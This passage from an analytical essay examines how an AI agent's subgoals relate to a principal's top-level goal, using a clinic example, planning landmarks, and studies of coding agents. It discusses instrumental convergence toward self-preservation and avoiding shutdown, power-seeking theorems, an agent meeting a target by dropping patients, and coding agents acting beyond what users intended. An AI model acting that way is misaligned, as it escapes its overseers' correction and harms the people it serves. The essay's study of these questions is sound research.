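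Those agents knew about keys only from playing the game, whereas a language model has read about them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small model OpenAI released in 2025. The model received the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

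The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key. The model collected that key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in an identical maze without a key.

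The result for the two routes is probably the clearest, since a model unaffected by keys would presumably take each route about half the time. The 75% figure is weaker evidence because it covers only the roughly 3% of moves that weren't optimal, and a random wrong move would often bring the model closer to the key anyway. The four-point drop in success is small enough to be chance.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with making progress in games, and that the instructions in the prompt don't always override this. If so, its tendency to pick up keys has a different origin from that of the maze agent, which needed keys throughout its training. The language model may have picked up the useless key because keys are so often a means to an end in other games.

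Both experiments apply Yudkowsky's test by cutting the link between a means and its end and checking whether the agent still pursues the means. The agent in the maze did, but the language model left the key alone in 83% of runs when the door was missing.

### Rules that outlast their purpose

The sociologist Robert Merton described the same failure in people in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938). He writes of groups in which instrumental activities are "transmuted into ends in themselves". A receptionist who closes a patient's file after three missed appointments, simply because that is the rule, is close to this extreme. At the other extreme, Merton describes groups that care so much about a goal that they would allow any method that works. A clinic agent that has only a 10% target, and would use any method to reach it, is close to these groups.

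Merton later applied the idea to bureaucracies and called it the displacement of goals. An organisation introduces a rule to serve some purpose, and trains its officials to follow it. In time they come to value following the rule for its own sake, even when it no longer serves that purpose. They become rigid, which makes it hard for the organisation to adapt.

His account of bureaucracy in *Sociological Theory*, which draws on Max Weber, helps explain why this is hard to prevent. General rules let officials sort each case into a category and treat it accordingly, so a superior doesn't have to give instructions every time. A rule therefore saves time only if officials usually follow it without asking what it is for. The clinic might as well not have the three-appointment rule if the receptionist has to consider its purpose for every patient, but if she never does, she will also close the files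 of patients it was never meant to exclude.

Organisations also have reasons to want officials who care about rules for their own sake. A receptionist who feels free to reconsider the rule may make exceptions for patients she likes or for those who argue best. An organisation could reasonably accept some pointless obedience in exchange for equal treatment. Displacement therefore differs from the three-state example, where the agent's attachment to the instrumental goal benefits no one.

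### Which reading survives?

None of this counts against the relational reading, which holds for the keys whether or not the agent also wants them for themselves.

The stronger reading is harder to defend. Two agents could collect the same keys and open the same chests throughout training. If one wants keys only for the chests and the other also wants keys for their own sake, they will behave differently once keys are plentiful. A defender could answer, as with Aristotle's example of honour, that some of the second agent's chains end at the keys. But a complete record of their training would not show this. To find where a chain ends, we have to know what the agent would do if the next link broke. That is the difference between means and ends, and there is no such difference on the stronger reading.

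Goals need not fall into two sharply separate kinds. The language model's tendency to favor a useless key was weak and intermittent, and a clinic can find it hard to stop making reminder calls that nobody there values. Ngo seems right that a subgoal's dependence on the goal above it comes in degrees, at least in people and trained systems. In Yudkowsky's ideal planner, that dependence would be all or nothing.

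The manager could find out how her agent treats reminders by giving it good evidence that they have no effect on her patients. If it stops sending them, they were a means. If it continues, its training or the way the clinic rewards it has made them partly an end. She can't run the same test on the 10%, because she never told the agent what the 10% was for, so it would have no reason to drop the figure if the figure stopped serving her purpose.

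## Once the top-level goal is fixed, do the facts settle the subgoals?

If the clinic's agent treats reminders purely as a means, it should send them only if they bring patients in, and whether they do is a matter of fact. The same is true of evening sessions, deposits and every other step. So perhaps the manager chose the only real end when she set the 10% target, and everything the agent does afterwards is finding out how to reach it.

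The view that the facts settle the subgoals comes from Simon's division between fact and value, in which choosing final goals is a value judgment and implementing them is a factual one. According to IS Theory's online summary of his work, *Administrative behavior, theory of*, people can validate a choice of ends only "by fiat or consensus", but can validate a choice of means empirically. *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024) quotes Simon's further claim that people can begin to reason only once they have values to achieve and facts about the world.

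There are good reasons to hold this view. People who disagree about whether reminders work can send them to half the patients and count who turns up, but no trial will show whether the clinic should aim for 10% or 5%. If the view is right, a subgoal doesn't express the agent's preferences, just as the total of a column of figures doesn't express the accountant's. A manager who leaves the subgoals to the agent is then only asking it to look something up.

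### Subgoals that every plan needs

Automated planning is a good test of this view because a planning problem specifies exactly the starting state, the goal and the effects of every action. If these facts still don't determine a subgoal, missing information can't be the reason.

The facts settle some subgoals. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) defines a landmark as a fact that, in every plan that reaches the goal, is true at the start or after at least one of the actions. Anything true at the start is therefore trivially a landmark, and so is the goal, because it is true at the end of every such plan.

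This example is adapted from theirs. A robot hand can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. The goal is to have C on A and B on D.

```
Start:                 One way to reach the goal:

D                      C   B
C   A   B              A   D
```

Here are four plans that work:

| Plan | Moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | D to the table, C onto A, B onto D |
| 2 | D to the table, B onto D, C onto A |
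| 3 | D onto B, C onto A, D onto C, B onto D |
| 4 | B onto D, B to the table, D to the table, C onto A, B onto D |

Every plan for putting C on A has to take D off C first, because the hand can't lift C while D is on it. "C is clear" is therefore a landmark, although the person who set the goal may never have thought about it. Simon's view is right about subgoals like this one, because the executor has no choice about them.

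The facts only partly settle the order of the steps. Hoffmann and colleagues call an order necessary if no sequence of actions can break it. For example, C must be clear immediately before the hand picks it up. They call other orders "reasonable", such as uncovering C before putting B on D. Plan 4 puts B on D first and still reaches the goal, but it wastes two moves.

The facts also leave open where D should go. Plan 3 puts it on B, and the other plans put it on the table. It has to go to one of these places at some point, because C can't move onto A while D is on either block. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) defines landmarks as logical formulas, which can include "or", so "D is on the table or D is on B" is a disjunctive landmark, even though neither half is a landmark by itself.

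If the principal also wants as few moves as possible, only plans 1 and 2 remain, and D has to go to the table. The added preference, rather than any new fact about the blocks, settles a subgoal that the original goal left open. Even then, the executor can make the last two moves in either order.

The clinic's goal has a disjunctive landmark too. Patients currently miss 200 of 1,000 appointments a month. To get that rate down to 10%, the clinic must either have fewer than 200 missed appointments or take at least 2,000 bookings. If it can't double its bookings, it needs fewer missed appointments, which the manager could see without an agent. Sending reminders isn't a landmark, because the clinic could reach 10% by dropping patients, and dropping patients isn't one either, because reminders might be enough. A designer could make reminders compulsory by writing no other method into the planner,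 but then the designer would have chosen the subgoal.

### When finding out takes too long

Even if a subgoal is a landmark, the executor may not be able to find this out in time. Hoffmann and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. No known algorithm decides every case quickly.

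The proof connects landmarks to whether a planning problem has a solution. To test whether "C is clear" is a landmark, we can delete every action that would uncover C and ask whether the goal is still reachable. If it isn't, every plan needs C to be clear. Conversely, to test whether a planning problem is impossible, we can add a shortcut to the goal that passes through a new fact and ask whether that fact is a landmark. It is one exactly when the original problem has no solution. So a quick test for landmarks would also be a quick test for impossible problems, and detecting those is known to be PSPACE-complete.

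This result is about the worst case. Some landmarks are obvious, such as that D has to come off C, and in practice planners use approximate methods that find some landmarks quickly. When Hoffmann and colleagues used these landmarks to guide existing planners on eight kinds of problem, two versions of a planner called FF became consistently faster, sometimes dramatically. Another planner, LPG, became faster on about half of the eight kinds. The plans were usually slightly longer.

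An executor often has to act before it has found the right answer, and what it does then depends partly on how it searches. This is so even if, as a defender of Simon's view could say, there is a right answer, as there is to a hard sum. In Simon's own account of such searches, which is the best known, people in organisations seldom look for the best option. They *satisfice*, or look for one that is "good enough". According to Simonsen, Simon's reasons included that people know only some of the consequences of each option and think of very few of the possible options. Understanding Society's *Herbert Simon’s satisficing life* (2011) adds that looking further may cost more than a better choice would be worth. This is obviously true of choosing a restaurant, but much less persuasive for decisions about life and death.

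The manager's target is a satisficing goal, because 10% is good enough and she hasn't said that 8% would be better. Suppose the agent considers its options one at a time and stops at the first that should reach the target. It will send reminders if it considers that option first, or drop patients if it starts there, so the subgoal can differ even when the goal and the facts are the same. Simon (1953), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, noted that models of rational choice commonly take the set of available options as given, rather than as something the chooser calculates. Whoever decides which options the agent considers, and in what order, may therefore decide which one it adopts.

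The agent's time limit can have a similar effect. Planning researchers borrowed Simon's word "satisficing", and Richter and Westphal's planner, LAMA, won the satisficing track of an international competition in 2008. LAMA finds a first plan quickly, then looks for lower-cost ones until it has tried everything or somebody stops it. Richter and Westphal warn that a planner that concentrates too much on cost may run out of time before it finds any plan. A version of LAMA that ignored cost solved far more problems of some kinds. An executor with ten seconds and an executor with an hour might therefore give the same principal different plans without either making a mistake.

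### What the facts leave open

Unlimited time would remove these difficulties, but some choices would remain. The least troubling are ties, such as the choice between plans 1 and 2. If the principal doesn't care which block moves first, the executor can toss a coin without affecting anything she values. Simon's view can easily accommodate ties.

Plans that differ in ways the principal never mentioned are harder to accommodate. Reminders and exclusions can both bring the clinic to exactly 10%, but in the earlier example reminders lead to 900 visits a month and exclusions to 765. The agent can establish these numbers and find out which patients would lose their places. But it can't work out from the numbers how much the extra 135 visits matter compared with, say, the receptionist's time.

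Simon describes a similar problem for a city opening a new street. The street will affect traffic speed, safety, property values, construction costs and how much each taxpayer pays. Engineers can estimate these effects for each design, but the final decision also depends on how much weight each effect gets. He adds that administrators assign weights even if they refuse to think about them. For example, a recreation department that mostly runs athletics for adolescent boys has in practice given that aim a large weight, whether or not anyone intended it.

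We can calculate the weights implied by a choice at the clinic. Suppose reminders cost $2,000 a month in staff time and dropping patients costs nothing. If the agent drops patients to save that money, it has in effect valued 135 visits at less than $2,000, or less than about $15 each. The agent needn't have considered this figure, and the manager might be appalled by it.

The goal may also be vague about what counts as reaching it. Simon's examples are public aims such as "justice" and "the general welfare", but even a percentage can be vague. The manager hasn't said whether a patient who cancels an hour beforehand has missed the appointment. Suppose the agent adds a cancellation link to every message, and 100 of the 200 people who would have missed appointments now cancel at the last minute. With 1,000 appointments booked, the missed-appointment rate falls to 10% if late cancellations don't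 count as missed, but stays at 20% if they do. Unless the clinic fills the empty slots, 800 visits take place either way. The agent could look up how other clinics define a missed appointment, but it still wouldn't know which definition the manager had in mind, or whether she had one at all.

### Would a complete ranking settle it?

Simon's defender can fairly reply that the trouble arises because the manager described her aims badly. If she had ranked every outcome from best to worst, taking into account visits, costs, fairness and anything else she cares about, the agent would only have to find out which plan leads to the outcome she ranks highest. The agent would have a choice only if several plans tied for first, and she wouldn't mind which of those it picked.

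This is correct for plans with certain results, but when results are uncertain, even a complete ranking isn't enough. Suppose the manager prefers 900 visits to 850, and 850 to 765. One plan is sure to produce 850, while another has an equal chance of producing 900 or 765. Her ranking doesn't show which plan to choose, because it doesn't show how much better each outcome is than the next. She would also need to give the agent numbers for how much she values each outcome, like the utilities in Yudkowsky's example of the sister with pneumonia.

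But a complete ranking specifies far more than a top-level goal does. The 10% target only separates outcomes that reach it from those that don't. If outcomes could differ in just ten yes-or-no respects, such as whether the clinic charges deposits or opens in the evening, there would be 1,024 of them to rank. Simonsen's notes use the term "economic man" for a person who has such a ranking and always picks the top option. Simon contrasted this ideal with real administrators. He thought real people can anticipate only imperfectly how much they will value an outcome they haven't experienced yet.

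The agent could instead treat the manager's other preferences as more facts to find out, by asking her or studying her past decisions. This is often sensible, but the agent would then be learning about her other ends, and no longer relying only on the 10% goal and the facts about the clinic. She may also never have considered whether to charge deposits to patients who can barely afford them. In that case she may have no view until somebody asks her, and if nobody does, the agent will have to decide.

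Simon's division holds in a weaker form. If somebody fixed every value that bears on a choice, the rest would be a matter of fact. But one stated goal doesn't necessarily fix all those values, and Simon didn't think it did. IS Theory describes decisions lower down an organisation as having a larger factual component than those at the top, which leaves room for some value judgments at every level.

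### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that we can predict some of an agent's subgoals even when we know almost nothing about its final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some subgoals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

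One of Bostrom's examples is self-preservation. If an agent's goal concerns the future, the agent can usually do more to achieve it by surviving. Another is keeping the same final goals, because an agent whose goals change will probably stop working towards its current ones. Bostrom points out that this argument doesn't apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will routinely change as it learns more. He also gives exceptions where an agent might change its final goals, for example by making promise-keeping one of them so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

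A convergent subgoal only needs to be useful, while a landmark has to be part of every plan that reaches the goal. A convergent subgoal is also supposed to be useful for most goals, but a landmark may matter for only one, as uncovering C does.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the thesis into mathematics. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure an agent's power in a state $s$ by

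$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for being in the state now, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the total reward an agent acting optimally can expect from now on, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$. $E$ averages over many possible reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves only the rewards the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step.

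In their main example, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has two places the agent can move between. It can stay in either place on the right, but in only one on the left. Suppose every place has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down receives the same reward forever, which is 0.5 on average. An agent on the right can stay in the better of its two places, which is worth 0.67 on average. The left room is worth about 0.58 on average to an agent that cares almost equally about all future steps.

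Their theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. No other action reaches these parts, and one contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other. If we take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, the action that leads to more options will be optimal at least as often as the other. For example, there are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the shutdown state and the two places on the right. The highest reward is on the right in four of them and on shutdown in two, so an agent that cares about the long run should usually avoid shutting down.

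Turner and colleagues proved this for optimal policies and left it to later work to extend the theory to systems that have learned their behaviour. They also conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also doubts that we can learn much by counting reward functions. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we swapped the moral values of these acts around, most of the resulting orders would rank something other than helping highest, but that gives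 us no reason to expect a decent person to attack her.

Thorstad's "Dreamland" example shows how much the count depends on how we describe the environment. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with ten connected states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If we shuffle twelve different rewards among these and the two places on the right, the highest will be in Dreamland ten times out of twelve. By the earlier reasoning, most agents should now want to go there. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues can either accept this, which gives designers an easy way to make agents harmless, or say that a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being shut down. But then we can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states.

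A defender could answer that designers often fail to give a system the reward they intended, so we should consider what happens under many different rewards. Thorstad accepts that this may be so but thinks it needs a separate argument. The failures in the previous section support him to some extent, because the agents that collected useless keys had learned a specific error from their training, which didn't resemble a random shuffle.

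Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a different problem, about what it means for an action to promote a goal. The obvious answer is that the action makes success more likely, but more likely than what? It can't always be "more likely than if the agent did nothing". Suppose Artie will get a job at Princeton as long as he does nothing, and will lose it if he sends so much as an email. Doing nothing then promotes his goal, although it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin's solution is to compare particular actions. Doing $\varphi$ *rather than* $\psi$ promotes a goal $G$ if

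$$\Pr(G \mid \varphi) > \Pr(G \mid \psi)$$

In Bostrom's most worrying example, an agent with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources. On Sharadin's account, whether acquiring resources promotes a goal depends on the alternative. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none does promote almost any goal, but agents will rarely face that choice. Acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous, but it doesn't promote every goal. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is just as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

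Bostrom's defenders might say that the million helps very slightly, because the price might have gone up. For an agent that maximizes its chance of success, even a tiny improvement is a reason to get more money, though perhaps a very weak one. An agent that satisfices would take the dollar and go to the shop. So the strength of the argument for convergence depends partly on when the agent stops looking for improvements, and its goal alone may not determine that.

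At the clinic, access to the booking system is a good candidate for a convergent subgoal, since the agent could do little for the manager without it. But the agent needs that access both to send reminders and to drop patients, so this subgoal doesn't help it choose between them. Keeping options open may help more. If reminders fail, the clinic can still drop patients next month, but if it drops them now and later changes its mind, some may already have found another doctor or gone without one. That is a reason to try reminders first while the agent doesn't know what the 10% is for, though it would be a weaker one if the manager needed to reach 10% by Friday.

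## How can we measure how much of an outcome the top-level goal determines?

The manager's 10% target rules out some of what her agent might do and leaves the rest to the agent. One way to measure the split is to count in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose the agent could adopt any of 16 equally likely programmes, and 4 of them would meet the target. Picking one programme out of 16 takes 4 bits. The target supplies 2 of them by narrowing 16 programmes to 4, and the agent supplies the other 2 by picking one of those:

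$$\log_2 16 = \log_2 \tfrac{16}{4} + \log_2 4, \qquad 4 = 2 + 2$$

By this count the manager has determined half of the outcome. If only one programme met the target, she would have determined all of it, and if all 16 met it, she would have determined none. Real programmes aren't equally likely, but the same method works with probabilities. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a one-in-16 outcome carries 4 bits and a near-certain one carries almost none.

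### Predicting the result from the request

Language models assign a probability to every piece of text, so researchers can apply this method to what people write with them. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, defined the human contribution to a text $y$ that a model wrote from a person's input $x$ as

$$\phi = \frac{I(x;y)}{I(y)} = \frac{I(y) - I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}$$

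$I(y)$ is the information in the text when the model has no input, and $I(y \mid x)$ is the information that remains when the model has the person's input. For the clinic, these are 4 bits and 2 bits, so $\phi$ is 0.5.

Xie and colleagues tested the ratio on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents, using six models that either polished a complete human text or wrote a new one from a summary, a title or a subject. The ratio tended to be lower when the person had supplied less. Human judges compared 1,500 pairs of cases, and their choice of which person had contributed more matched the ratio 95.93% of the time. The researchers had left out pairs whose scores were within 0.1 of each other, which made agreement easier. They warn against equating an informational contribution with creativity or authorship.

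A more serious problem for delegation is that $\phi$ can attribute the effect of the agent's preferences to the goal. Suppose the agent always chooses reminders once it has the 10% target. Its choice is then certain, so $I(y \mid x)$ is 0 and $\phi$ is 1, as if the manager had determined everything, although three other programmes also met her target and only the agent's habit ruled them out. The ratio measures how predictable the result is from the request and the model together, which is the goal's own contribution only if the model has no preferences among the ways of meeting the goal.

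The result also depends on which programmes we count. Suppose we include programmes that have nothing to do with attendance, such as repainting the waiting room, and the total rises from 16 to 1,024. Only the original four meet the target, so the goal now supplies 8 of the 10 bits and $\phi$ rises to 0.8, although the agent's options haven't changed.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean make this objection to $\phi$ in *Value Over Language Model* (2026), pointing out that even the least informative real request describes a task. They compare a document with what a model would write from the task description alone. Their program extracts the document's facts or claims, removes them a few at a time, and has the model rebuild the document from what is left. It stops when the rebuilt versions are no more surprising than similarly rebuilt versions of the model's own document. If three of ten facts remain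 at that point, the score is 0.7. A reviewer who finds several flaws in a paper and asks a model to write them up could therefore get a high score even though the model wrote every sentence.

*The Value of a Prompt* (2026) changes the measure to also count the thinking that a prompt saves the model. The manager might save her agent a week of analysis by mentioning that the last bus leaves before the clinic's late appointments, even if the agent would have reached the same plan without her. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) uses the difference $\log_2 P(S \mid I) - \log_2 P(S)$ to measure how much some background information $I$ raises the probability that a model assigns to a solution $S$. Estimates from ten models agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.91. This makes the estimate reproducible, but models with similar habits could agree and still attribute to the goal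 choices that came from those habits.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, starts from what a system does and measures how well a particular goal predicts it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, imagine a mouse with cheese to its left or right. For each level of success the mouse could have, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal. They then take the best of these predictions and subtract what a random guess would score:

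$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\pi'} \; E\left[\log \pi'(d \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $d$ is the mouse's move, $s$ is the position of the cheese, $\pi'$ is the predicted behaviour and $n$ is the number of possible moves. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 with natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident.

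At the clinic, an agent that always meets the target scores 2 bits, whether it varies its choice among the four successful programmes or always sends reminders, because the target alone predicts each of the four equally well. MEG therefore avoids the problem with habits, and here it equals the simple count. But if a less competent agent meets the target only half the time, the best prediction gives each of the 4 successful programmes a probability of 1/8 and each of the other 12 a probability of 1/24. The score then falls to about 0.21 bits, even though the manager's instruction still leaves the same four programmes open.

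The score also doesn't depend on where the goal came from. An agent that dropped patients to make its own work easier, and happened to reach 10%, would score the full 2 bits even if nobody had given it a target. MEG is evidence about what a system is pursuing, but it doesn't measure what a principal's instruction ruled out, which she needs to know to understand what she has delegated.

One of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments comes close to that question. They trained programs to reach a goal area in a small grid and enlarged the area in stages. As the goal became easier to meet, it predicted the programs' behaviour less well. But the programs always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal, "reach those squares", still predicted their behaviour very well. Similarly, an agent that always sends reminders scores 2 bits for "reach 10%" and 4 bits for "send reminders". The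 2-bit gap is a rough measure of how far the agent has narrowed the manager's goal.

They also proved that if a system's actions can affect a goal only through some intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the goal. For example, if an agent can affect attendance only by changing which patients receive reminders, its behaviour will fit an aim about who receives reminders at least as well as any aim about attendance. Telling the two aims apart may therefore require the earlier test, in which the link between them is broken.

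Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed a rival measure. They compare how likely a policy is to be picked at random with how likely it is to be picked by someone who first chooses a random goal and then a good policy for it. Their measure also addresses whether a system has goals, but not who chose them.

### Changing the executor

An experiment can avoid some of these difficulties by holding the request fixed and changing who carries it out. If two executors choose different means under the same conditions, the request didn't determine the choice.

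The best evidence so far comes from software development, where developers now give coding agents short requests and let them choose the tools. Ong and Vikati (2026) collected 2,430 responses from Anthropic's coding agent for *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, a study published by their research group, Amplifying. They used three models and four software projects. A typical request was "add user authentication", and none named a tool. They could identify a main choice in 2,073 responses.

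For testing and releasing code, the agent picked GitHub Actions 93.8% of the time, which leaves about a third of a bit of uncertainty. Under a ratio like $\phi$, most of that predictability would count as the effect of the request, though GitHub appeared nowhere in the request. In 252 cases (12%) the agent built something itself instead of using an existing product.

The agent's choices also depended on the project. For authentication, it chose a ready-made tool 91% of the time in one web project and always wrote its own code in the Python project. Some of this difference reflects which tools suit which project. But the three models share much of their training, and Ong and Vikati note that they can't separate a tool's quality from how often it appeared in the training data. They also used Claude Code to extract the choices from its own answers, which could have introduced a bias.

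Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, also for Amplifying, then gave the same requests to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The two agents' most frequent choices matched in 7 of 12 categories. In one of the others, Claude Code recommended Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic owns, in 63% of responses, and Codex recommended it in 13%. Codex recommended Statsig, which OpenAI owns, in 27% of responses about controlling the release of new features, and Claude Code never made it the first choice. Ong warns that this doesn't show deliberate steering, since differences in training data or documentation could produce the same pattern. Whatever the cause, a developer who asked only for a way to release features gradually could get a different product depending on the agent.

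These were early-2026 models, and newer ones may choose differently. The design would still work with them. A clinic could use it by giving two agents the same target and records and comparing their plans.

### Changing the wording

A principal could also get different means by phrasing the same goal differently. In their first study, Ong and Vikati asked for each kind of tool in five ways, and the choice was the same 76% of the time on average. They found that the type of project mattered more than the phrasing.

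*Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) examines larger choices, such as a program's framework, its database and how it divides its work. Coding agents make these choices in seconds, usually without recording their reasons, and people rarely review them as design decisions. The researchers had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times, each time from a different prompt. The first prompt asked for a chatbot that answered questions from a list, the second asked for answers in a fixed data format, and the third gave the chatbot three tools. The programs had 141, 472 and 827 lines of code, respectively.

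Konrad and colleagues present this as an illustration, not proof. It shows less about wording than it might seem to, because the three prompts specify different tasks. A chatbot that can look up an account needs code to do so, much as the block puzzle required uncovering C.

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison between two prompts, one that listed the features a system needed and one that added guidance about how to organise it. Without the guidance, the agent still built every required route (an address at which the system accepts requests), but used a simpler, flatter design. It scored an average of 3.00 out of 10 for following the intended architecture, compared with 7.67 with guidance, though there were only three trials of each. The prompt without guidance didn't describe the intended architecture, so the low score shows that the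 list of features left the design open, not that the agent failed to follow instructions.

Sagenschneider (2026) measured such effects on a larger scale in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*. An agent made the same 60 changes, one after another, to two versions of a program. One used Spring, a common framework in which new rules usually go into existing code, and the other used OfficeFloor, in which each new rule becomes a separate piece. Some runs gave the agent only the change request. Others added an automatic quality check, the formula for scoring the code's structure, a review by a second AI agent, or a paragraph asking for well-structured code. With ten runs of each combination, the agent made 6,000 changes.

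The total complexity of the finished programs varied by only 7% to 20%, depending on the measure. The location of the changes varied much more. In the Spring version, 34% of the changes were concentrated in one file when the agent had only the request, but 12% when it also had the formula. In the OfficeFloor version, the figure was 11% with only the request and stayed close to that under all the outside instructions, though the AI reviewer raised it to 15%. The same additional instruction can have a large effect in one setting and almost none in another.

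Sagenschneider created OfficeFloor, which he discloses prominently. He also gave the agent a guide for the OfficeFloor version that told it to use small, separate pieces, which may partly explain why other instructions had less effect there. A prompt with a scoring formula also adds a goal as well as changing the wording. The agent implemented each new rule correctly in more than 99% of cases, but in most comparisons, rules that had worked before failed more often after the extra instructions or reviews. The runs therefore did not all meet the larger goal of a working program equally well.

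### Leaving out a detail

In those experiments, several designs could be acceptable. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied requests where only one action was right but the instruction didn't always identify it. Their 69 tasks were operations on software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a server. For each task, they wrote 32 versions of the instruction (2,208 in all) and kept the system and the correct action the same. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do.

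The table combines five agent-model pairings and includes only runs in which the agent acted. A safe success is a run in which the agent did the right thing and nothing more.

| What changed in the instruction | Safe success | Acted on a wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Target: named exactly → vaguest | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
| Intended action: clearest → vaguest | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
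| Possible damage: contained → widespread | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

An agent could often work out a vaguely described action if it had the exact target, but it couldn't work out a missing target by inspecting the system. If eight branches fit the words "the old one", the instruction lacks 3 bits of the information needed to identify the right branch, and a guess will be wrong seven times out of eight. The agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer. Warnings about possible damage had almost no effect on what they did or whether they acted at all. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the risk was contained and 64.0% when it was widespread.

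Between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted went beyond what the user intended, depending on the pairing. The agents ran without asking for permission at each step, and two of the three models were small, so the rates may not apply to current systems or to closely supervised ones. But the experiment distinguishes choices the user leaves to the agent from details the user fails to specify, which a count of bits combines. A manager who doesn't mind which of eight fonts her agent uses has given it 3 bits of discretion. A manager who wants a particular patient's file closed, but describes him so vaguely that eight patients fit, has also left out 3 bits, though she hasn't given the agent any discretion over whose file to close.

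### Two weaknesses of a count

Any count of bits depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, so it can change even when nothing at the clinic does. Suppose each of the clinic's 16 programmes can send its messages at 16 times of day, and we count each combination as a separate programme. There are now 256 programmes, of which 64 meet the target. The goal still supplies 2 bits, but the agent now supplies 6, so the manager's share drops from a half to a quarter. If we list the 16 times separately only for the reminder programme, 19 programmes out of 31 meet the target. Treating all 31 as equally likely, the goal then supplies 0.71 bits.

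A coarse division has the opposite effect. In Ong's comparison, six of the seven agreements between Claude Code and Codex were in a category called "Custom/DIY", which covers anything an agent would build itself. Two agents could write completely different systems and still count as agreeing. MEG has the same problem because its value can change if we record attendance as a percentage instead of "target met" or "target missed".

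The other weakness is that a count gives a trivial difference the same weight as a serious one. Amin, Lu and Yin demonstrated this with $\phi$ in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026). They asked models to write news articles from a title and to include eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11". The codes added nothing to the news, but a model can easily copy them from the prompt and can hardly predict them without it. For one model, the same articles averaged 85% human when the scoring model had the whole prompt and 15% when the researchers hid the codes from it.

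They showed that the score of a text is an average of the scores of its parts, weighted by how surprising each part is without the prompt:

$$\phi = \sum_k w_k \phi_k$$

If an article accounts for 80% of the surprise and scores 0.40, and a string of codes accounts for 20% and scores 0.95, the total score is $0.8 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.51$. A manager could therefore raise her apparent contribution by telling the agent to put a long reference number in every message, because she would determine more of the text even though she had no more influence on what happens to her patients.

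### Measuring what the manager cares about

Both weaknesses come from counting outcomes without asking how much they matter to the principal. An alternative is to take the programmes that meet her goal and measure how far apart they are in her own valuation. If $G$ is the set of programmes that meet the goal and $V(y)$ is what programme $y$ is worth to her, the spread is

$$S(G) = \max_{y \in G} V(y) - \min_{y \in G} V(y)$$

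Suppose the manager values each visit at $60 and subtracts any extra cost to the clinic. Reminders and exclusions have the same effects as in the earlier examples. Evening sessions also bring 900 visits but cost more. Deposits discourage some bookings, leaving 950, and patients miss 95 of those.

| Programme that meets the 10% target | Visits a month | Extra cost | Value to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
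| Reminders | 900 | $2,000 | $52,000 |
| Deposits | 855 | $500 | $50,800 |
| Evening sessions | 900 | $5,000 | $49,000 |
| Dropping patients | 765 | $0 | $45,900 |

The spread is $6,100 a month. Before the change, the clinic's 800 visits were worth $48,000, so dropping patients would meet her target but leave her worse off than doing nothing.

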